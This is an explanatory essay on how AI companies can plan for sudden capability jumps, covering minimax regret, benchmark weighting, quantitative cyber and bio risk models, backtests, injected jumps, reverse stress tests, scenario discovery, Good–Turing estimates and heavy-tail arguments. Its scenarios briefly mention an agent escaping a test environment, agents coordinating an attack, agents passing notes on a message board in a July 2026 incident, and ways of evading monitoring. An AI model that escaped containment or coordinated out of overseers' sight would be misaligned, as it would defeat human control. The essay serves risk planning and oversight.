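Minimax regret compares each option's loss with the smallest loss available in the same scenario, and the difference is the option's regret. If a jump happens, a company that carried on loses 100 when it could have lost 30, so its regret is 70. If the trend continues, a company with heavy safeguards loses 21 when it could have lost 1, so its regret is 20. The rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest, and here that is the plan. The method counts wasted money as well as disaster, and it requires the losses but not probabilities. However,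 adding another option can change the regret of the existing ones.

The choice depends on the jump's probability only under the first rule. On these figures, the plan beats carrying on if the jump is more than about 1.2% likely, and the heavy safeguards beat the plan only if it is more than about 63% likely. A company that used this rule but left the jump out of its scenarios would carry on as before.

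### Weights that nobody chose

An average score also contains weights, even if nobody set them deliberately. If an index averages five benchmarks, one of them on cyberattacks, a model that gains 20 points on that benchmark and nothing elsewhere gains 4 points on the index. If the publisher splits the cyber benchmark into two similar halves and counts each as a full benchmark, the same model gains 6.7 points, although the questions and its answers are the same.

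The Epoch Capabilities Index fits a statistical curve instead of taking a plain average, but its scores still depend on how benchmarks are chosen and divided. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which uses the same method, acknowledges that splitting a benchmark in two effectively doubles its weight. The paper's benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning, so a jump confined to another skill would show up weakly. Users can give more weight to the benchmarks that matter to them. The paper also suggests fitting the curve to individual questions. An arbitrary split would then be harmless, but a benchmark such as MMLU, with about 16,000 questions, could outweigh one with a few dozen.

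### Estimating probability and harm

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes six steps for quantifying real risks. An analyst chooses scenarios, then breaks each one down into the number of attackers, the attempts each attacker makes in a year, the chance of success at each step of the attack, and the damage from a successful attack. The analyst estimates these quantities for a world without AI and selects benchmarks that indicate how much a model would help. Experts then judge how each quantity would change if a model could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. Finally, a computer repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges to produce a distribution of total harm.

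The experts make their estimates separately, discuss them and then revise them. In a small check on the estimates for the world without AI, the researchers falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, and he objected to all three. This shows that a reviewer can catch gross errors, but it is weaker evidence that the other nine probabilities were right.

One risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work, so the researchers also tried using language models to make the estimates. In the companion study of cyberattacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), human experts worked on one scenario and language models produced estimates on a larger scale. Jackson and colleagues see a risk of circularity, because the estimators are the same kind of system as those being assessed.

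This process can give a jump too little weight at several points. For cyberattacks, the example categories of attacker, target and method give 560 combinations, which the analyst narrows down partly by asking which have been common in the past. Murray and colleagues acknowledge the resulting bias but think it may be acceptable over twelve months, because new kinds of scenario probably make up a fairly small part of the risk. That defence works only if new kinds of scenario add little harm as well as having a low probability, which is not the case in the four-scenario example.

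The ranges in Murray and colleagues' method also describe uncertainty about an average, so they can miss rare extremes. If an ordinary attack costs $1 million and one in 10,000 costs $10 billion, these rare attacks double the average cost. Murray and colleagues say their method probably underestimates total risk in such cases, and they recommend modelling tail risks separately. If a new model can solve every task the experts considered, the analyst also has to extrapolate beyond their answers.

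### A floor for cyber risk and none for biology

Anterola and colleagues build on this method to look for minimum thresholds that all the leading companies could share. For each route to harm, they multiply attempts per year by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtract the harm expected without AI. They add up the results for all routes and multiply the total by an exposure factor. This factor is 1 if anyone can use the model through a public interface, lower if access is restricted, and can be higher if people can download the model.

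Suppose criminals attempt some type of fraud 1,000 times a year, succeed 10% of the time and cause $1 million of harm with each success. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If AI raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 12%, the expected harm rises by $80 million to $180 million. With an exposure factor of 0.1, the increase would be $8 million.

Anterola and colleagues estimate that a publicly available model at the level of Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion of harm a year. Common, low-skill crimes such as phishing account for 73% of it, so frequent small losses outweigh rare large ones, the reverse of the four-scenario example. But the researchers chose the division between routes to fit an estimate of $500 billion a year for all cybercrime, and the true total could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They also left out any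 benefit from AI that helps defenders. They therefore put little weight on the exact figure and make a strong claim only about public access, where the additional harm exceeds $1 billion a year across that whole range.

The proposed minimum threshold for cyber risk doesn't use the dollar figures, so errors in them wouldn't affect it. A model reaches the threshold when its rate of finishing AISI's 32-step attack simulation, with a fixed limit of 100 million tokens, is distinguishable from zero. The expected-harm model helps explain why finishing matters. Both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which finished 2 of its 10 attempts, would have triggered stronger safeguards.

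Anterola and colleagues' threshold requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, which is meant to avoid relying on one lucky attempt. But with the type of interval they specify, a single completion always meets that condition. A model with a true completion rate of 5% would finish at least once in ten attempts about 40% of the time, so two equally able models could easily get different verdicts. Requiring the lower end to exceed some positive rate would make the verdicts more stable, but someone would have to justify the rate, and Anterola and colleagues chose zero partly to avoid that argument.

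They could not set even a provisional threshold for biological weapons. Analysts can compare estimates of cyber risk with records of breaches and results from simulated attacks, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that the number of attempts is effectively zero, nobody has observed a success rate for the whole process, and casualty figures are hypothetical. No single existing test covers the whole process, leaves room for models to score higher, and is accepted across the field.

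The available tests mostly measure whether a model can provide information, which is only part of the process. If the chance of success at the planning stage rose from 50% to 100%, the chance of completing the whole process would at most double, and difficult physical stages could keep it very low. Anterola and colleagues consider this protection temporary, because laboratory automation and biological design tools are making the physical stages easier. Multiplying the probabilities of each stage can also understate the risk when an attacker has more than one way to complete a stage. Two independent routes, each with a 10% chance of success, give a 19% chance that at least one works.

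They can describe the threshold they would want, based on expert estimates of how much AI helps at the hardest stages, but those estimates don't exist yet. They consider this kind of modelling infeasible for automated research, so they use the fixed-baseline rule on the pace of progress there instead.

### Where a jump's probability could come from

The most obvious source is the record of past jumps. On Anthropic's index, one of nine frontier models, Mythos Preview, stood far above the trend. If every new model has the same chance of a jump, the 95% confidence interval for that chance is about 0.3% to 48%. Mythos Preview also caused far less than the loss of 100 in the example, so the chance of a jump that harmful is presumably lower, by an unknown amount.

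More data would arrive slowly. An observer would need to see nearly 200 releases in a row without a jump to favour a 0.5% chance of a jump per release over a 2% chance at odds of 20 to 1.

Forecasters could supply a probability, but their record on AI is short. One of the few clear results is the 2021 contest on mathematics scores, in which their forecasts were far too low. Extrapolation has done better in at least one backtest. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that a straight line fitted in September 2024 would have only slightly underestimated the best models' general scores over the following year, even though reasoning models spread during that time. But this result is weak evidence about any one dangerous skill.

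*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that the field lacks forecasts whose outcomes are now known, so nobody can check how well calibrated the forecasters are. The Forecasting Research Institute published the first results from its long-term expert panel only in November 2025, so there has been little chance to test whether the panel's members can tell a 0.5% risk from a 2% one.

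Experts also disagree widely, and their answers depend on the wording of the question. In the most recent large survey that the RAND report cites, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey a year before. The median for full automation of labour was 2116. Different wordings of the same definition can move the answer by 10 to 15 years, about as much as the median moved between the two surveys. Some leaders of AI companies expect human-level AI within one to four years. People in the same organisation, with similar training and the same data, often reach very different conclusions. These forecasts are also about when AI will reach a certain level, which it could do in the same year through either a steady climb or a sudden jump.

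Analysts can combine several risk models, and Jackson and colleagues describe a method from weather forecasting that gives more weight to models that have predicted well. After a period without capability jumps, though, a model that assumes they never happen may have the best record, so this method could give the least weight to the models that allow for them.

### Whether scenarios need probabilities

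Berkowitz (1999), in *A Coherent Framework for Stress-Testing*, argued that a stress test without probabilities gives no guidance on how much its results matter. Banks ran their stress tests outside their ordinary risk models, so they had two sets of forecasts and no known way to combine them. Berkowitz proposed including the stress scenarios in the risk model, which would require assigning each a probability. For AI, Jackson and colleagues similarly conclude that scenarios without numbers cannot support a defensible threshold.

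A company that doesn't assign probabilities to scenarios may spend heavily on whichever one its staff find most vivid, and it has no principled way to compare a capability jump with the more ordinary risks that compete for the same budget. If it declines to pay for a response plan, it is acting as if a jump were very unlikely, even if it never states a probability.

The opposing view starts from deep uncertainty, where people cannot agree on the probabilities or even on how to model the problem. In a spreadsheet, a guess of 2% then looks as well founded as a figure based on thousands of past cases. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, published by RAND, an American research organisation that has long advised on defence, recommends planning for scenarios that are plausible, consequential and challenging, especially where preparation is inadequate. Defence planners,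 for example, prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. The report also recommends forecasts that depend on what decision-makers do, because a 20% forecast doesn't show whether a particular action would change the risk.

RAND still thinks trends in computing power and investment are useful for forecasting. It advises governments to agree in advance on signs that would make them reconsider their plans, such as AI completing multi-week software projects without help. It also argues that preparations for hard scenarios often help in easier ones, as the response plan in the example does when progress speeds up steadily.

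Language models drafted most of the RAND report, while human researchers directed the work, checked the facts and revised the drafts. The researchers corrected errors such as invented citations, and they acknowledge that the models might share blind spots. The report synthesises existing work, so its planning advice depends on its argument and the defence analogy rather than on new evidence.

That argument is persuasive about which scenarios to include but less helpful about how much to spend on them. "Plausible" is a rough judgement of probability, and a planner with a limited budget still has to rank the plausible cases. Berkowitz is right that the ranking needs some idea of likelihood, but it may not need a precise one. In the four-scenario example, people who put the jump at 2% and at 20% would both choose the response plan, because both figures lie between 1.2% and 63%. Someone who put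 it at 0.5% would refuse to pay for the plan, and planners would then have to settle the disagreement about probability.

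## Checking a scenario set for missing jumps and tail events

Planners who disagree about whether a jump is 0.5% or 2% likely have at least put the jump on their list. No weighting rule can make up for a scenario that nobody wrote down. Several methods help to find such gaps, and they find different ones. To compare them, suppose a fictional AI company plans for the coming year with six scenarios:

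1. Progress continues on trend.
2. Progress slows.
3. Progress runs at twice its usual pace all year.
4. Criminals use the company's public model for cyberattacks.
5. Thieves steal a copy of the model.
6. One agent escapes from a test environment.

### Backtests

The company can first test whether its method for writing scenarios would have worked in the past. It picks a past date and writes a scenario set using only what it knew then. Then it lists what happened over the following months and checks whether at least one scenario covers each outcome.

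Suppose the company picks the end of December 2025 as its cutoff and tests its scenarios against the next six months, using Anthropic's index, on which Claude models had been gaining 13.6 points a year. (That trend line includes a model from February 2026, so the backtest uses a little information from after the cutoff.) If the pace had doubled on 1 January, a model released in early April would have scored about 3.6 points above the old trend line. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above it, beyond even the fastest scenario. The set has no scenario with a one-off gain, so the company adds one with a gain as large as Mythos Preview's, equal to about five months of progress at the old pace.

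Had the company tested the six months before that, it would have found nothing wrong, because no earlier Claude model stood far above the line. This is a general weakness of backtests. If jumps arrive at random, 0.75 times a year on average, the chance that a window of t years contains none is e^(−0.75t):

| Length of window | Chance that it contains no jump |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 69% |
| 1 year | 47% |
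| 2 years | 22% |
| 4 years | 5% |

A scenario set with no jumps would pass a six-month backtest about 69% of the time. A set that allowed for jumps would be at most about 1.5 times as likely to pass, so a pass is very weak evidence that a set covers them. A failure is far more informative. A four-year window would usually contain a jump, but it would start before GPT-4 came out, when models and tests were very different. Sliding a short window forward a week at a time produces many more backtests without adding any jumps to the data.

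The best-documented backtest of an AI forecast is the September 2024 extrapolation in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which came out slightly too low. The researchers chose that date as a hard case because reasoning models were just arriving. This makes the result more impressive than a success in a quiet year, but one hand-picked window can't show how often such forecasts fail.

What counts as "slightly" also depends on the scale. The paper finds that a model's time horizon in its data rises roughly as e^(3.69 × score). A model that scored 0.2 units above its predicted score, less than a fifth of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5, would have a time horizon about twice as long as predicted. A company should decide how large a miss counts as a failure before it looks at the results.

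Hindsight is hard to remove from any backtest, because the people who rewrite the scenarios remember what happened. Forecasts published in advance avoid this problem. For example, the same paper extends its trend to October 2028, when the best model would have a time horizon of about 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends that institutions independent of the companies whose future they predict systematically compare influential forecasts with outcomes as evidence arrives.

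### Injecting an artificial jump

A company can simulate a capability jump instead of waiting for a real one. It adds a gain of known size to its test data at a known date, runs its scoring and alarms as usual, and records whether and how quickly they respond.

Engineers have long tested vehicles and robots this way. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) describes a tool that alters messages between a vehicle's components while a separate monitor checks whether the vehicle still follows its safety rules. Robustness tests of this kind have found software that fails when time appears to run backwards, and a robot that windmilled dangerously when it received infinity as a joint angle.

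*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* injects accelerations into simulated AI progress. Its detection method had a high false-alarm rate, and it detected an acceleration 27% faster when every model sped up than when only a quarter of them did. A jump at a single company may therefore take longer to detect. The simulated benchmarks also became steadily harder over the years, whereas a company's fixed suite may leave scores too little room to rise. If the company's alarm is set to go off at a ten-point gain and the best score is already 93%, no jump can trigger it.

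Suppose the fictional company's alarm goes off when the average score on five benchmarks rises by ten points. In a test, the company simulates a 40-point gain on the cyberattack benchmark and no change on the other four. The average rises by only 8 points, so the alarm doesn't go off. The company has a plan for criminals who use its model in cyberattacks, but the alarm is supposed to trigger that plan, so the plan doesn't start either. The company needs a separate alarm for each dangerous skill.

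Adding points to a spreadsheet checks what happens after a test produces a score, but not whether the test would have registered the new ability. Checking that requires a model that really is better, which the company can get by using a stronger scaffold, as happened with Claude Opus 4.6 on the chip-code task. The company could give its testers the improved version without telling them and see whether they notice. Both methods require someone to choose which ability to raise, so neither will reveal an ability that nobody has thought of.

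### Working back from a failure

A reverse stress test starts from a failure and searches for the conditions that would cause it. In 2026, the European Central Bank had 110 banks assume that their main capital ratio fell by at least three percentage points (*Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks*, 2026). Each bank then devised geopolitical events that would cause such a fall, traced how those events would affect its profits, and described how it would respond. The banks could not assume any new government support.

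The exercise produced varied scenarios, including wars, sanctions, energy shortages and cyberattacks. About a quarter of the banks mentioned a conflict in the Middle East. The banks also differed greatly in how large a shock they needed to reach the target. The ECB notes that a bank needing an implausibly large shock may have low risk, or its model may underestimate the shock's effects. A company that finds its plans could survive any jump smaller than five years' progress should ask which explanation applies.

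The formula for safety margins can also run backwards to show how large a jump would cause a failure, which is more useful than knowing that the margin "includes a jump". For example, if a developer tests every six months, holds a 6.7-fold margin, and expects time horizons to double every four months, the margin is worth 2.75 doublings. Ordinary growth uses 1.5 of them, and a measurement that is too low by a factor of 2.3 uses another 1.2. That leaves about 0.05 doublings, so a jump worth six days of progress is enough to cause a failure.

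The fictional company starts from an outcome in which a model with dangerous cyber skills runs for a month without extra safeguards. Working back, it finds its security team could install the safeguards in time even if progress ran at double pace, unless the same people were busy containing an escaped agent. Each scenario is manageable alone, but no scenario in the set combines two of them. Similarly, the ECB found that many banks planned to take the same kinds of action in a crisis, and these actions may work less well if the banks all take them at once.

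A reverse stress test avoids the argument about plausibility, but participants still have to choose the failure and imagine its causes. Past events can limit the choice of failure too. The ECB set its target with past crises in mind, in which the typical loss was between 2.25 and 2.5 percentage points.

### Scenario discovery

Scenario discovery uses a computer for more of the search. Analysts simulate a plan in many possible futures, mark the ones in which it fails, and look for a simple description of what those futures share. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes this as running the analysis "backward", from a plan to the futures that matter for it. Bryant and Lempert described a computer-assisted version in *Thinking inside the box* (2010). The online guide *scenario discovery* lists later uses in climate policy and water management.

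The usual algorithm is the Patient Rule Induction Method, or PRIM. It starts with a box that contains every simulated future, cuts a thin slice off one side so that failures become more common in what remains, and repeats. Analysts judge the final box by its coverage (the share of all failures inside it) and its density (the share of futures inside it that are failures). *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) notes that decision trees often score better on both measures, but that studies have generally found PRIM more useful for policy analysis.

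Suppose the fictional company's plan leaves nine months of slack. A jump uses up some of it, and the time the company takes to respond uses up more, so the plan fails if the two add up to more than nine months. The company simulates futures with jumps of 0 to 12 months and response times of 0 to 6 months, spread evenly. Half of them end in failure. It then tries three boxes, defined by the size of the jump alone:

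| Box | Coverage of failures | Density of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Jump of more than 5 months | 94% | 81% |
| Jump of more than 7 months | 78% | 93% |
| Jump of more than 9 months | 50% | 100% |

The five-month jump that the company added after its backtest is too mild, because it breaks the plan only if the response takes more than four months. An eight-month jump would be a better test. A backtest can't identify the event that would break the plan, because that event may not be a repeat of the worst recent one.

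A small jump with a slow response can be as bad as a large jump with a quick one, so the true boundary between success and failure is slanted, and no box fits this example perfectly. *REDS* (2019) describes versions of PRIM that allow slanted boundaries, but their rules are harder to explain to a board of directors.

The percentages in the table are shares of simulated futures and don't show how likely a failure is. The algorithm also can't find a danger that the simulation leaves out. If the company's model treats every agent as independent, the company can run a million simulated futures without producing one in which agents organise an attack together.

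### Estimating what nobody has seen

An estimate of how much is missing can help even if nobody can identify the missing part. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a method that came out of his work with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking at Bletchley Park, as *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts. The quantity of interest is the missing mass, the probability that the next observation will be of a kind not yet seen. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) states the Good–Turing estimate of it:

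missing mass ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of observations

Say the fictional company has logged 200 cases of unwanted behaviour by its models, and 12 kinds appear exactly once. The chance that the next case is of a new kind is about 12 ÷ 200, or 6%. Over the next 20 cases, the chance of at least one new kind is roughly 70%. Intuitively, the company nearly missed the kinds it saw only once, so if there are many of them, it probably missed others.

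The estimate is less exact than it looks. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a guarantee that holds whatever the distribution. With probability at least 1 − γ, the error after N observations is no more than

1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ) ÷ N)

With 200 observations and 95% confidence, the guaranteed margin of error is 36 percentage points, so the missing mass could be as high as 42%. The typical error is much smaller, probably a few points, but a company that wanted a guaranteed margin of three points would need about 28,500 observations.

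The estimate also depends on how people sort the cases. If a reviewer grouped the 12 unique cases into four kinds with three examples each, the estimate would drop from 6% to zero without any change in the models. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) addresses this by comparing written descriptions of failures and counting a failure as new if it is not similar enough to any earlier one. This makes the judgement consistent, though someone still has to set the similarity threshold.

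The paper also replaces the single estimate with an upper limit. Testers can check it after every session and stop whenever they like. Where the true probability was known, the limit held at least 95% of the time, as intended. Limits built on the Good–Turing estimate held every time, which suggests they were looser than necessary.

Like the tail forecasts for language models, these estimates depend on the source of cases staying the same, so the fictional company's 6% could be accurate now but useless once the company launches a much better model. The figure also doesn't measure how harmful a new kind of failure would be.

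### How automated driving measures coverage

Developers of automated cars have gone further than AI evaluators in measuring what a set of scenarios contains. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) examines whether the scenarios cover the conditions a car is designed for and whether they cover what happened in the recorded driving data.

To answer the question about design conditions, they label scenarios with tags, such as "truck" or "slower vehicle", and count how often each tag appears in each category of scenario, such as another car cutting in. With a target of n examples for every combination,

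coverage = sum of min(n, examples found) ÷ (n × number of tags × number of categories)

The cap at n keeps thousands of examples of one common situation from making up for a missing rare one.

The researchers applied this to drone recordings of more than 100,000 vehicles on German motorways, with 18 tags and ten categories. Coverage was 100% for a target of ten examples and fell below 100% for higher targets. The rarest combination, in which the car changes lanes in front of another vehicle while a nearby vehicle moves right, appeared 12 times in more than 200,000 scenarios.

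De Gelder and colleagues found that about 75% of moments in the recorded data belonged to at least one scenario. In the other 25%, there was no other vehicle nearby, or none doing anything on the list. Adding a category for "no vehicle ahead" would raise the figure to 100%. That is a reasonable addition, but they warn that very general categories, such as "driving on a motorway", could also reach 100% while leaving out important details. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a review of the field, similarly says that methods that group similar scenarios represent the range of situations well only if the list of features used to describe the scenarios is complete.

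The fictional company can borrow the idea of tags and sort its scenarios by whether the model is in testing, in internal use, in public use or stolen, and by whether one agent is acting or many. The original six scenarios fill three of the eight combinations, for a coverage of 38%, and none involves many agents. If the company had not thought to record the number of agents, the same scenarios would fill three of four combinations, and coverage would rise to 75% only because the list of tags was worse.

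De Gelder and colleagues distinguish coverage from completeness, which concerns whether the data themselves have gaps. They also distinguish the conditions a car is designed for from those it meets. Measuring either difference remains future work, even though engineers in this field can film the road.

### The heavy-tail objection

Koopman, who has worked on the safety of automated vehicles for about 30 years, doubts that finding and fixing gaps one at a time can ever make a system safe enough. He imagines two cars that each meet a dangerous surprise once per million miles, and tests both for a billion miles:

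| | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Average distance between surprises of one kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Share of kinds seen in testing | Practically all | About 1% |
| Distance between surprises after fixing those seen | Practically unlimited | 1.01 million miles |

Both test programmes find about a thousand surprises, and the engineers fix all of them. Car A becomes very safe, while Car B barely improves because its surprises have a heavy tail. Each kind is extremely rare, but there are so many kinds that together they account for most of the risk.

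Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* describes many of these surprises as new combinations of ordinary things. For example, a car should stop at a fixed stop sign and then drive on, even if a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should stay stopped. The OpenAI incident in July 2026 also combined familiar things, since faulty tasks and agents that leave notes for one another had both appeared before.

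Passing the same tests again does not show that a scenario set is complete. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) cite the "pesticide paradox", in which engineers who debug a system until it passes a test suite remove the bugs that the suite can find, but may leave others that differ only slightly.

Good–Turing can help show whether a tester's situation is more like Car A's or Car B's. After a billion miles, each of Car A's surprises would have appeared about ten times, and the estimated chance that the next surprise is new would be close to zero. Nearly all of Car B's thousand surprises would have appeared just once, which gives an estimate of about 99%. Koopman's figures are illustrative, and he put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" on his slide. Whether AI models' failures have such a tail is an open question, but a developer with a good incident log could start to answer it. The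 fictional company's estimate of 6% is closer to Car A's, at least for its present models.

If the tail is heavy, adding scenarios has little effect, and a company needs protection that doesn't depend on predicting the cause. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) recommends that vehicles be able to detect surprises and stay safe while uncertain. Robotaxi companies now use remote human assistants for this, which works only if the car detects that it needs help and the person has time to give it. An AI company could prepare to halt all its agents quickly, whatever they are doing. That would have been useful in July, even if nobody had foreseen the message board.

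### What has been tried on AI

Researchers have already applied some of these methods to AI. They have backtested forecasts of general capability, and Anthropic has backtested its slope ratio, but apparently no one has backtested a complete set of AI scenarios. Injecting jumps has worked on simulated benchmark scores, but there seems to be no published case of a developer injecting one into its own working suite and following it through to the decision about safeguards. Researchers have very recently begun to use the Good–Turing approach in pre-deployment testing of AI systems.

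Reverse stress tests come from banking and scenario discovery from public policy, and using them on AI evaluations is still largely a proposal. Coverage metrics for driving apply to one kind of AI system, but motorway scenarios are easier to list because they involve a limited number of lanes and vehicles. The closest counterpart for language models is Huang and colleagues' grid of motives, capabilities and ways to evade monitoring, but nobody knows whether its categories are complete.

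Injection is probably the best place for a developer to start. It doesn't require a history of past jumps or agreement on how likely the next one is, and a company can run a simple version in an afternoon with its existing scores.
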